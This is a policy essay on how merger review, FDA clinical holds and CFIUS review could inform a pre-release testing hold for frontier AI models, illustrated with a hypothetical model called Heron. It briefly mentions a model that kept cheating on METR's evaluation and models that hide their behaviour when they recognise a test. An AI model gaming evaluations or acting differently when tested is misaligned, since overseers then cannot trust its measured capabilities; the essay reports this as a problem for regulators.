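Filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, while second requests rose by only about 38%. The following year there were nearly as many filings, but second requests fell back to 47. The extra deals may have been less worrying. Or the agencies may have had enough staff for only about 50 full investigations a year, whatever the number of filings. The FTC complained of a lack of capacity in 2021. Filings are rising again. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 for fiscal 2026, about a fifth more than the preliminary count a year earlier.

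The long wait led to changed deals more often than blocked ones in fiscal 2025. The agencies took action against 18 deals that year, two of them outside the filing system. Companies agreed to change nine of the deals or their terms, often by selling part of a business, and abandoned four. The government sued over the other five. The Justice Department later settled both of its lawsuits. The FTC lost its case against a merger of two makers of medical-device coatings, but the buyer still sold part of its coatings business.

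### How long a full investigation takes

The Act's two fixed periods add up to 60 days, but full investigations take much longer. The law firm Dechert tracks those it considers significant. The nine that ended in the first half of 2026 averaged 9.9 months, with a median of 10.8, according to its *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). The average was down from 12.3 months in 2025, a record high according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026*. Akin, which runs a separate tracker, also found that reviews after a second request were getting shorter in 2026.

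The fixed periods thus account for about a fifth of the time. Delays that the companies accept and the gathering of documents take up most of the rest. Dechert advises companies to plan for about 10 months, plus another 6 to 12 months if they want to be able to fight the government in court.

These averages come from a minority of cases. Akin points out that the agencies publicise relatively few outcomes of second requests, and the investigations they close quietly may be shorter. Still, under a law with a 30-day waiting period, the deals that officials worry about most can wait ten months.

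### How the clock bends

An agency that is still unsure on day 30 can issue a second request or let the wait end. A second request delays the deal by months, so the buyer may prefer to withdraw its notice and file again, which starts a new 30-day wait. Lawyers call this pulling and refiling. Under the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, the buyer pays no new fee if it refiles during the first wait and before any second request. National Law Review's *FTC Under Pressure* describes the result as a 60-day wait instead of a 30-day one. The agency gets another month without having to give reasons, and the companies avoid a much longer investigation if the agency resolves its doubts in that time.

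Companies that have received a second request can sign a *timing agreement*, in which they promise to wait longer than the Act requires before closing. The FTC's *Premerger Notification and the Merger Review Process* describes such extensions as a way to resolve remaining issues without litigation. A company may agree to one because officials who run out of time might sue instead of letting the deal proceed.

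In July 2026, the Justice Department published a new model agreement that cut the usual wait after compliance from 90 days to 60, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*. The new wait is still twice the 30 days in the Act. The model also offers a faster option, in which companies first send the documents most likely to settle the matter and then meet with the division's leadership within 21 days. Within 14 days of that meeting, the division closes the investigation, narrows the second request or insists on full compliance, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Antitrust Division Institutionalizes Quick Escalation to Front Office* explains. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* warns that companies choosing this option must promise to wait longer before closing.

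The FTC's lawsuit over the work-uniform suppliers Cintas and UniFirst shows the effect of this flexibility. The FTC sued on 2 December 2026 to block their $5.5 billion merger, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests. The Act's 30-day wait after compliance would have ended about a month before the lawsuit, so the companies had probably agreed to wait longer.

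In August 2021, when the FTC was receiving around 300 filings a month, it began sending letters to companies whose deals it had not finished investigating by the end of the waiting period. The letters warned that the investigation remained open and that the companies would close their deals at their own risk. WilmerHale's *The FTC's New "Warning Letter" in Merger Reviews* (2021) noted that a letter did not mean the FTC had found the deal unlawful. Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to the letters in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2021) because she feared that the system Congress had designed was "suffering death by a thousand cuts".

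The letters did not change the FTC's legal powers, because it could already sue after a deal had closed. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) added that it had very rarely done so. But a buyer that received a letter had to decide whether to combine two businesses that a court might later order it to separate. The letters let the FTC discourage buyers from closing without issuing a second request or defending a decision in court.

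### The fight over the filing form

The agencies can screen a deal in 30 days only if the notice contains enough information. In 2024 the FTC decided that its form, almost unchanged since 1978, did not collect enough, and added about 20 categories of information and documents. The FTC estimated that the new form, which came into use on 10 February 2025, more than tripled the time and cost of filing, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026).

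Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the form down on 12 February 2026. The Act allows the FTC to require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a merger. The court read this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs, and found that the FTC had not shown that the longer form would catch more illegal mergers or save enough staff time. In March, an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and the agencies went back to the old form. According to Collins, the appeal is on hold until 31 December while the agencies consider a revised version.

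An AI statute that let an agency decide what a notice must contain could run into the same trouble, perhaps when the agency first asked a developer for a model's weights. Senator Warner's bill largely avoids this because it lists what developers must hand over. A bill that leaves the list to regulators should at least require them to keep a record of which items helped find dangerous models, because a court may ask for it.

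### A short wait for most models and a long one for a few

The merger system's most useful idea for AI is to screen every model quickly and reserve the long wait for those that give testers a reason to worry. With 25 covered releases a year, the rough guess used earlier for CAISI's workload, a 2.1% rate would mean about one long hold every two years. That is probably too low, because a threshold that covers only the most capable models would select the hard cases. The biggest mergers are a closer comparison. Four of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion in fiscal 2025 received second requests, and at that rate about five models a year would face a long hold.

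Sorting models this way would also save testers' time. If CAISI tested 20 models for 14 days each and five for 56 days each, it would need 560 team-days a year, compared with 700 if every model got 28 days. Its two hypothetical teams would then be busy 77% of the time instead of 96%, so a cluster of launches would cause shorter delays. A fee could pay for more staff. Merging companies pay a fee that rises with the size of the deal, and about $100,000 per release would cover the salaries of a third team.

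A quick screen could pass a dangerous model. Merger officials can often spot a worrying deal from the companies' market shares and internal documents, but a model's most dangerous ability may appear only after weeks of elicitation. A two-week test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence than a merger filing that raises no concerns.

### An extension that depends on the filer's answers

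In the Heron example, Calder answers the second request by delivering the version without safeguards on 1 March. Under the merger rule, the hold could then last another 30 days, until 31 March. The testers finish on 17 March, which leaves two weeks to agree on a repair or go to court.

This arrangement gives Calder a reason to answer quickly, since every day it takes adds a day to its wait. It also limits the testers, who must make their request before the first period ends and cannot add a third period without a judge's approval.

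Tying an extension to an information request works less well when the developer did not cause the delay. Merging companies already hold most of the evidence officials need, but testers have to produce much of the evidence about a model themselves. When METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model kept cheating, no document from OpenAI would have solved the problem. In such cases, testers might request information they did not need just to get the extra 30 days. An AI rule would therefore work better if it allowed extensions for specific test findings as well as for unanswered requests.

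Timing agreements could also improve on the informal holds of last summer. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 without any public deadline for the government's decision. Under a published model timing agreement, it would have known when it would get a meeting and when officials had to decide. But such agreements are not fully voluntary, because the government can threaten to sue a company that refuses to sign.

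### What happens if the wait was too short

The merger rule can let deals proceed by default partly because the government can still sue afterwards. A court can order a merged company broken up, though this is slow, costly and often incomplete. A developer can withdraw an online model far faster. A warning letter like the FTC's of 2021 might therefore work for such a model, provided the government had the power to order its withdrawal.

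For published weights, the same letter would be almost useless, because a threat to sue the developer does not affect copies already in circulation. Harm could also come sooner, since a bad merger typically raises prices over months or years, while someone could use a dangerous model within hours of downloading it. Letting the hold lapse is therefore much riskier for open weights. A rule copied from merger law should give testers either a longer first period or an easier route to an extension when a developer plans to publish the weights.

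Federal clearance does not prevent states from challenging a merger either. After the Justice Department cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026, a group of states sued to block it, as Dechert reported. States also sued over the merger of broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna after it received federal clearance. California, Colorado and Washington have passed laws giving them access to federal merger filings. States could similarly challenge the release of a model cleared under the main AI bills.

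## The thirty-day wait for new drugs in human trials

A drug maker that wants to try a new drug on people must also notify the government and wait 30 days, and may begin if it hears nothing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block the trial on its own authority, whereas merger officials need a court order. One permitted reason is that the FDA has too little information to assess the risk.

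### What the sponsor files

The company or researcher responsible for a trial, the *sponsor*, files an investigational new drug application, or IND. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's continuously updated text of the regulation, lists what the application must contain. The sponsor describes what the drug contains and how it is made, supplies full data from each animal safety study, and reports any earlier use in people, including any country that withdrew the drug on safety grounds. The sponsor also names the people who reviewed the animal results and concluded that a human trial was reasonably safe. Doctors running the trial get an *investigator's brochure*, which summarizes the drug's known effects and risks. Each trial has a *protocol*, which sets out the doses, who may take part and how doctors will watch for harm.

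Trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people under close observation, Phase 2 no more than several hundred, and Phase 3 up to several thousand. The FDA expects less detail for Phase 1 than for later phases.

The 30-day wait starts when the FDA receives the investigational new drug application (IND), and the agency must tell the sponsor that date in writing. The IND takes effect 30 calendar days later unless the FDA objects, or sooner if the FDA clears it early. It allows the sponsor to test the drug in humans but not to sell it, which requires separate approval. Under the 1938 drug law, that approval was automatic if the FDA did not object within 60 days, but Congress dropped this rule after the thalidomide disaster.

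An ethics committee called an institutional review board must also approve each trial, so the sponsor cannot start just because the FDA has not objected. The 30-day wait applies once per IND. After that, the sponsor can start another trial of the drug as soon as it has sent the protocol to the FDA and the board has approved it.

### The clinical hold

The FDA stops a trial by issuing a *clinical hold*. Despite the name, this is different from the 30-day wait. It is an order with no end date, and so a form of prohibition. The FDA can issue it during the 30 days or at any time after a trial has started. For a Phase 1 trial the grounds are:

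- the trial exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run it;
- the investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the IND lacks the required information needed to assess the risks;
- in a trial for a life-threatening disease, the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because the drug might harm fertility or a fetus.

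In Phases 2 and 3 the FDA can also object that a trial's design is clearly too poor to meet its aims.

The fourth ground limits the FDA only loosely in practice. It refers to information on the regulation's list, and the last item on that list is any other relevant information that the FDA requests.

The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before issuing a clinical hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can order the hold by telephone with a brief explanation, but must send a full written explanation within 30 days. A *full* hold stops all work under an IND, while a *partial* hold stops only some of it, such as one protocol. A trial already running cannot enroll new patients, and patients already on the drug should stop taking it unless the FDA decides that stopping would be less safe.

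To end the hold, the sponsor must answer every issue raised in the hold order. The FDA must then reply in writing within 30 calendar days, a duty Congress wrote into law in 1997. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still cannot start. The drug rule therefore lets a trial proceed by default until the FDA objects and blocks it by default afterwards.

Suppose Calder had filed Heron under a copy of this rule. On 3 March the testers still don't know how much a novice could do with Heron. They can stop the release that day for lack of information, but they must send Calder a written explanation by 2 April. If they finish testing on 17 March and Calder sends a complete response on 24 March, they have until 23 April to answer. Under the merger rule, Calder could have released Heron on 1 April unless a court intervened.

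### If the sponsor disagrees

A sponsor that disputes a clinical hold starts with the division that imposed it. If the disagreement is scientific, the sponsor asks to meet the division's director, even though the director or someone acting for the director issued the hold. The sponsor can bring its own consultants and suggest outside experts, but the FDA decides whether to invite those experts. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as late replies. Merging companies get a more independent first appeal against a second request.

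Lawsuits over clinical holds are rare. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019 over two holds, arguing that the FDA had given no warning and no reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the clinical hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have helped, though the FDA might have lifted the hold anyway.

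Ending an IND altogether requires more steps. The FDA normally has to propose termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond and, if it rejects the response, offer a hearing. It can skip those steps only when a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger, and the sponsor gets its hearing afterwards.

### How often the FDA stops a trial

In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on clinical hold within 30 days, according to the centre's own database. The rate was a little higher for rare diseases (11.8%) than for common ones (8.3%). Of 956 cancer products submitted between 2014 and 2017, the FDA put 75 on hold, a similar rate (7.8%).

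Most of the 2013 holds concerned gaps in the filing. The letters cited problems with the trial plan in 67 cases, the drug's quality or manufacture in 60 and the animal studies in 39, and many cited more than one problem. A typical problem with a trial plan was the lack of clear rules for when to stop giving a patient the drug. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section. Only about 13 holds involved harmful effects already seen in animals, and five involved known hazards that the plan had not addressed.

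Within a year, 64 of the 125 held applications were active, so more than 95% of the year's applications could proceed. Most of the other evidence on how long holds last comes from company announcements, because confidentiality rules keep the FDA from discussing individual applications. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) lists 39 announced holds on cancer drugs, 29 of them over toxic effects.

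| Clinical holds studied | Source of the data | Time until lifted |
|---|---|---|
| 125 on first-time applications, fiscal 2013 | FDA records | Median 111 days, for the 64 lifted within a year |
| 39 on cancer drugs, 2016–2021 | Company announcements | Median 74 days for toxic effects, 108 for manufacturing problems |
| 33 on cell and gene therapies, 2020–2022 | Company announcements | Average 6.2 months, for the roughly 80% lifted by the end of the study |

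The announced holds are probably not typical, because listed companies have to tell investors about serious setbacks, while a university researcher whose trial is held over an incomplete form does not have to announce it. In the cell and gene therapy group, the most common trigger was a patient's death or another adverse event. Averages that leave out unresolved holds also understate how long holds last.

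Clinical holds cost small companies more than large ones. Snyder and colleagues found that the median loss in market value from holds over toxic effects was 15% for small and medium-sized biotechnology companies and zero for large drug companies. A new AI developer with one model would be vulnerable like a small biotechnology company. A 111-day hold would also last about as long as METR's time horizons take to double.

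### Questions on day 29

A regulator that can stop a trial for lack of information can also do so when it is short of time. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer in private practice and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold "after three or four or five rounds". He said there was suspicion that the FDA was buying time because its deadline is so short. This is his view, and nobody has published data on when the FDA sends its questions.

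Some indirect evidence supports this. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, listed his staff's workload among the reasons for clinical holds on cell and gene therapies, along with inexperienced sponsors and missing information. An overworked reviewer takes less personal risk by imposing a hold than by rushing a clearance. Carpenter described the same incentive for a regulator protecting its reputation.

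Cell and gene therapies are the drug field most like frontier AI, because the products are new and reviewers are still working out what to ask for. Clinical Leader (2024) cited an analysis in which these therapies accounted for 40% of clinical holds but only 2% of listed trials. Their share of holds is much smaller in the FDA's own counts, obtained by Pink Sheet. The drug centre issued 380 holds in fiscal 2022 and the biologics centre issued 115 in calendar 2022. Cell and gene therapies accounted for 70 of these, or about 14%. Between 2018 and 2022, holds on these therapies fell from 147 to 70, while the drug centre's holds rose from 234 to 380. Neither series includes the number of applications, so they don't show whether the FDA became stricter.

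Talking to sponsors earlier may reduce clinical holds. In 2023 the biologics centre began a pilot for cell and gene therapies, which Tull, Boehmer and colleagues assessed in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*. Inside Health Policy (2025) reported that the pilot reduced holds. Some of the assessors worked at the FDA, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

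The FDA is now trying something similar for first human trials in general. Under a pilot that opened to applications in September 2026, sponsors work with a research institution and send the FDA parts of the IND for comment as they finish them. The 30-day clock stays the same and starts only when the FDA has the whole application (Wicks, 2026, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*). The agency hopes to impose fewer holds by finding problems earlier, and it also wants shorter filings. Sponsors who fear a clinical hold routinely send more data than a Phase 1 trial needs, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026).

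In *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program*, the National Center for Health Research objected that the FDA had not shown its 30-day review to be a major barrier, and cited the 2013 hold rate. The objection seems right about the review itself, but the hold rate doesn't reflect the months sponsors spend preparing to avoid a hold. A short hold on AI models could create a similar hidden delay while developers prepare for it.

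### What would carry over to AI models

FDA reviewers can finish their review in 30 days because the sponsor, like a merging company, has already produced the evidence. A close copy of the drug rule would require an AI developer to file its own test results, the exact version tested and the records behind each score. The hold would not start until the file was complete. Testers could then use the hold to check doubtful results and run tests the developer had left out.

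This works only if the tester can trust the file. In drug regulation, laboratories follow set standards, FDA inspectors can examine the records, and the agency can end an IND that contains an untrue statement of a material fact. AI developers choose most of their own methods, and there are few settled standards for running the tests. A statute that borrowed the filing duty would need some of these safeguards too.

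"Too little information" would also be a useful ground for holding an AI model. When METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a tester with the FDA's power could have asked for better evidence before release. But a drug sponsor can usually find out what is missing and supply it, for example by running another animal study. For some AI risks, such as a model that hides its behaviour when it recognises a test, no existing test would settle the question. A hold for lack of information would then last until the science improved, which could take years. To prevent that, an AI rule could require the tester to name the missing evidence and the result that would end the hold, and to lift the hold if no such evidence can be obtained. Whether to include that last requirement is a hard choice, since the models that testers understand least may be the most dangerous.

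The biggest difference is the number of people exposed. After the 30 days, doctors may give a drug to a few dozen volunteers who know the risk, and can take them off it if something goes wrong. A model like Fable 5 can reach hundreds of millions of people, and anyone harmed by a cyberattack that used it would not have agreed to take part. Treating a regulator's silence on day 30 as permission is therefore much safer for a Phase 1 trial than for a general release.

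A staged release of an online model is a better match. Trusted partners would get access after the first wait. The developer would give notice before each wider stage, and the government could stop the expansion at any time. A partial hold could block only the hacking functions, much as OpenAI restricted them in GPT-6 Astra. The early stages would reveal less than a drug trial does, though. A toxic drug harms the volunteers who take it, so a trial with even 20 of them may reveal the problem, but a hospital using a model to repair its own software has no reason to find out how a criminal would use it. Testers therefore have to attack the model deliberately while partners are using it, and the developer has to watch for misuse as access widens.

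Published weights have no equivalent of Phase 1. The drug regulation has a stricter track for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. Such a trial needs written authorisation from the FDA, rather than just the absence of an objection, and the FDA must give its written decision within 30 days. A rule for open-weight models could likewise block release until the tester authorises it and set a deadline for the tester's decision.

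## National security review of foreign investment

Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565), the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, some smaller investments, and some purchases of land near ports and military bases. The Treasury chairs it, and the other permanent members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two White House offices. CFIUS judges threats to national security, partly on secret evidence, so its work is closer to what an AI tester would do than the work of merger and drug officials, who mostly judge evidence that the companies can see.

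### The clock

The buyer and the target usually file a joint notice. Under the U.S. Code, CFIUS has ten business days to accept it or comment on it, provided the companies concede that CFIUS has jurisdiction over the deal. Once it accepts the notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a *review* and, if it needs more time, up to 45 more for an *investigation*. In extraordinary circumstances it can extend the investigation once, by 15 days. If it refers the deal to the President, the President has another 15 days to decide. A case can therefore take up to 120 days from acceptance.

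The U.S. Code (2014) gave CFIUS 30 days for the review. According to amendment notes on CustomsMobile, Congress raised this to 45 days in 2018 and rewrote the time limits for the investigation.

Officials use almost all of the time they have. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*, published in August 2026, cases from 2025 that closed during the review took a median of 45 days, and those that closed during the investigation took a median of 91. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. A 45-day hold on AI models might likewise last the full 45 days, even for harmless models, unless testers had a reason to finish sooner.

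The clock also stops when government funding lapses. Lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total, and the longest affected only parts of one member, the Department of Homeland Security. Under the same rule, a 30-day AI hold that began on 15 September 2025 would have ended on 27 November. Without the rule, it would have ended on 15 October, while the testers were on furlough.

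### Who must file, and what clearance is worth

Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory for certain investments in businesses that develop or make critical technologies, which the regulations define largely using export-control lists. It is also required for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer and the target handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For smaller risks, companies can file a short declaration instead of a full notice.

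Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal gets a *safe harbour*, meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will review it again unless, for example, the companies misstated something important or seriously broke a condition of the clearance. A buyer can legally close many deals without clearance, but HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS's power to call them in never expires. The safe harbour applies only when CFIUS formally concludes its work, so a buyer would gain no protection if a deadline passed without a decision.

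A safe harbour could give AI developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme like the one in the June 2026 order. It would be harder to design than the CFIUS safe harbour, because the facts of a deal are mostly fixed when CFIUS clears it, while people keep finding new jailbreaks and better scaffolds after a model's release. An AI safe harbour would need an exception for new evidence of danger, which would remove much of its value to the developer.

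### How cases end

CFIUS reviewed 207 notices filed in 2025. The table shows how many reached each stage or outcome. A notice can appear in more than one row.

| Stage or outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Went to investigation | 114 | 55% |
| Received the 15-day extension | 8 | 4% |
| Withdrawn and refiled | 51 | 25% |
| Withdrawn, and the deal abandoned | 10 | 5% |
| Cleared under a mitigation agreement | 15 | 7% |
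| Prohibited by the President | 2 | 1% |

Seven of the ten abandoned deals ended because CFIUS could find no adequate safeguards or the companies refused the ones it proposed. The other three ended for commercial reasons. Prohibitions are rare, and presidents decided nine cases out of 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025.

CFIUS reviews commonly reach the longer investigation stage, whereas only about 2% of eligible mergers receive a second request in antitrust review. This is partly because companies tend to notify CFIUS only of deals that might raise a security question. The law also requires an investigation of deals involving critical infrastructure or foreign government control unless officials find that they pose no threat.

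If frontier models also turned out to be hard cases, and 55% of 25 covered releases a year needed a long test, CAISI would have to run about 14 long tests a year. At 56 days for each of those and 14 days for each of the other 11 releases, it would need about 940 team-days a year. Its two hypothetical teams would provide 730, so the queue would keep growing.

### Withdrawing and refiling

The law allows one 15-day extension, but companies can get far more time by withdrawing and refiling their notice, which starts a new 45-day review. In most of the 2025 withdrawals, CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted longer to consider its terms. Companies withdrew and refiled 18% of notices in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

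Merging companies can withdraw and resubmit a filing without permission, but withdrawing one from CFIUS requires the Committee's approval, so both sides have to want more time. The companies usually do, because the alternative may be a referral to the President. Officials may prefer more time to deciding on incomplete evidence.

Suppose the rule for Heron, Calder's fictional model, let a developer withdraw its notice and refile it to start a new 30-day hold. Calder does this on 3 March, with testing unfinished, and the new hold runs until 2 April. The testers finish on 17 March and Calder repairs the safeguards by 24 March, which leaves nine days to check the repair. But Calder would refile only if it expected the government to block Heron otherwise. Senator Warner's bill gives nobody the power to block a model, so under it Calder would release Heron without refiling.

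Refiling also lets officials meet every deadline in the statute while a single deal waits most of a year. An AI law that allowed refiling could limit the number of refilings and require the tester to publish the total days from first notice to final outcome.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. Most of the dates up to January 2025 come from U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025), a court filing that gives the companies' side of the dispute.

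| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | The companies submit their notice |
| 14 March | President Biden says U.S. Steel should stay in American hands |
| 26 March | CFIUS accepts the notice and the first clock starts |
| 9 May | The investigation begins |
| Probably late June | The companies withdraw and refile, starting a second clock |
| 23 August | They ask to withdraw and refile again |
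| 31 August | CFIUS sends its first written list of concerns |
| 17 September | CFIUS grants the request; the third clock runs from 24 September |
| 7 November | The third clock reaches the investigation stage |
| 23 December | CFIUS, unable to agree, refers the deal to the President |
| 3 January 2025 | Biden prohibits the deal |
| 7 April | President Trump orders a new review within 45 days |
| 21 May | CFIUS reports to Trump |
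| 13 June | Trump allows the deal on conditions |
| 18 June | The companies complete it |

CFIUS took 272 days from accepting the notice to referring the deal, almost exactly three full 90-day periods. The second refiling moved the decision from September to seven weeks after the presidential election. The companies had asked for that refiling, but CFIUS did not answer for 25 days, with the existing period due to end on 23 September.

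The companies complained most about how CFIUS used the time. By their account, it named no security concerns for five months. It then sent a 17-page letter on the Saturday of a holiday weekend and gave them one business day to reply. The companies offered binding commitments on production, investment and an American-majority board, and sent four versions of a draft agreement. CFIUS staff replied that they were in "listen mode" and had no authority to negotiate.

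An AI hold could go wrong in the same way if testers shared no findings until the end. A rule could require them to give the developer provisional findings by a fixed day. In the Heron example, the testers first break into the simulated network on 15 February. If they told Calder that day, it could start work on the safeguards a month before the final result.

The prohibition did not settle the matter either. Biden's order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal unless CFIUS extended the deadline. The Biden administration then moved the deadline to June (Bernard, *Trump orders new CFIUS review for USS*, 2025). The order also reserved the President's power to issue further orders, and Trump relied on that clause to reopen the case.

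Trump's order, also in the Federal Register, repeated Biden's finding that the buyer might act in ways that threatened national security, but added that conditions would deal with the threat. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) write in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that no President had reopened a review closed by a predecessor before, and argue that this weakens the finality of CFIUS decisions. Trump's order contains the same reservation, so a later President could revisit the deal.

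### Conditions as the price of clearance

CFIUS can clear a risky deal if the companies sign a *mitigation agreement*. These agreements typically keep certain technology away from the foreign owner, or require the company to separate its computer networks, appoint an approved security officer or director, or tell the government before it moves data. Outside auditors and government inspectors check compliance.

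The U.S. Steel agreement went much further by giving the government a *golden share*, a single share with special rights. It lets the President appoint a director and veto moves such as changing the company's name or headquarters, shifting jobs abroad or closing certain plants. Nippon Steel also committed to invest nearly $11 billion by 2028, according to S&P Global (2025). *Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel is done* (Levy, 2025) reported that the companies did not publish the agreement itself. Cooley and colleagues believe the golden share is the first perpetual one to come out of a CFIUS case, and see nothing to stop the Committee from demanding others.

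A company that needs clearance to close a $14 billion deal will accept terms that the government could not otherwise impose. An AI developer waiting to release a finished model while its rivals sell theirs would be in the same position. Useful conditions might restrict hacking functions to vetted customers, set a deadline for fixing reported jailbreaks, or require the developer to give new notice before publishing the weights. A statute could list the permitted conditions and require the government to publish each agreement, with secrets removed, to stop officials from asking for a golden share or favours to political allies.

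Enforcing conditions also takes staff. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and it had ended 23 during the year. At that rate they last about ten years on average. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, so it would make more sense to attach long-term duties, such as security rules, to the developer than to the model. Conditions would do little for a model with published weights.

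### Secret evidence and divided agencies

CFIUS need not show companies its classified evidence, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that it must show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. Secrecy would do more damage in an AI review, because Calder cannot repair Heron properly without knowing how the testers broke in, while a foreign buyer can offer safeguards without knowing exactly what evidence intelligence officials have about it. If the NSA's test results were as secret as its benchmark, a few engineers at each developer would need security clearances before the hold began.

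A review by several agencies also needs a way to settle disagreements before the deadline. CFIUS works by consensus. In the steel case the companies believed about two-thirds of the agencies, including Defense, State and the Treasury, found their offer sufficient, while the US Trade Representative led the opposition. The disagreement sent the case to the President, who had 15 days to decide. An AI hold run by the NSA, CISA and Commerce would need a similar tie-breaker, or one official who can decide alone. Otherwise the default rule would in effect settle the dispute, and a single agency could block a model by objecting under a default-block rule or let a dangerous one through by stalling under a default-proceed rule.

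### Reasons other than security

Biden announced his view of the steel deal 12 days before CFIUS accepted the notice. The companies alleged that he wanted support in Pennsylvania from the steelworkers' union, and that the rival bidder Cleveland-Cliffs had worked with the union's leaders to get the deal blocked. Their evidence is one-sided, but it includes public statements by the union, Cleveland-Cliffs executives and Biden.

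CFIUS did give a security reason, that lower output at U.S. Steel could cause shortages in industries that matter to national security. The law allowed that argument because its list of factors includes the domestic production that defence needs. The list ends with any other factor that the President or the Committee considers appropriate, which makes it hard to show that a decision rests on something other than security. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower, since it specifies the kinds of harm, the number of victims and the amount of damage. An AI law with an open-ended list would let a White House hold back a model because of the model's politics or at the urging of a competitor.

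### One deal or many releases

Nippon Steel had to buy U.S. Steel only once, and the mills were still worth buying after the review. A frontier model loses value much faster. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow more than fivefold in the 272 days CFIUS took to review the deal, and few developers would still want to launch the model they had submitted.

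When a developer releases models often, testers can build on what they learned from its earlier filings. In 2025 the Treasury began a pilot that collects detailed information from foreign investors before they file, so that officials have less to learn about the investor when reviewing each deal. AI testers could keep a similar file on each developer's security, safeguards and testing methods, and use the hold to test the new model.

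Frequent filing also makes developers easier to pressure. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel sued three days after Biden's order, partly because they had little left to lose. An AI developer that releases several models a year might accept a condition it thought unlawful rather than challenge the officials who were about to review its next model.

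## What happened where the default rule changed

Merger review, drug trials and foreign-investment review differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the default rule. Congress has twice changed the default within a single field, for new drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. Both times, it replaced a rule that let a product proceed if the agency did not act in time with one that blocked the product until the agency acted. In a third field, water permits, the default stayed the same, but states and applicants worked around it for years. These cases don't cleanly isolate the effect either, because staffing, workload or other parts of the law usually changed too.

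### Thalidomide and the sixty-day rule

On paper, the 1938 drug law let a new drug go on sale by default if officials did not act in time. The law, which the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018) reproduces, barred sale until the maker's application took effect, on the 60th day after filing unless officials postponed it in writing. They could postpone it only to study the application, and only to the 180th day after filing. To keep the drug off the market longer, they had to offer the maker a hearing and then issue a refusal, which the maker could appeal to a federal court. Grounds for refusal included having too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.

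On 12 September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on the West German market since 1957. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018), drawing on the very favorable European reports Merrell submitted, writes that the FDA considered the application routine and assigned it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. If nobody had objected, Merrell could have started selling the drug on 11 November, in time for the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best.

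Kelsey writes in *Autobiographical Reflections* that on day 59 of every application, someone in the office checked that a letter had gone out if a reviewer had any concern. If everyone forgot, the drug was approved when the deadline passed, and Kelsey understood that this had happened once.

A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each reviewed the file, and any one of them could hold it up. The pharmacologist questioned how much of the drug animals absorbed, which made its apparent harmlessness in them less reassuring. Many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was incomplete, rather than using the postponement or the refusal. This reset the clock to 60 days without approving or rejecting the drug, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. The historian John Swann said in WTOP's *She stood between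 a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that the clock restarted several times.

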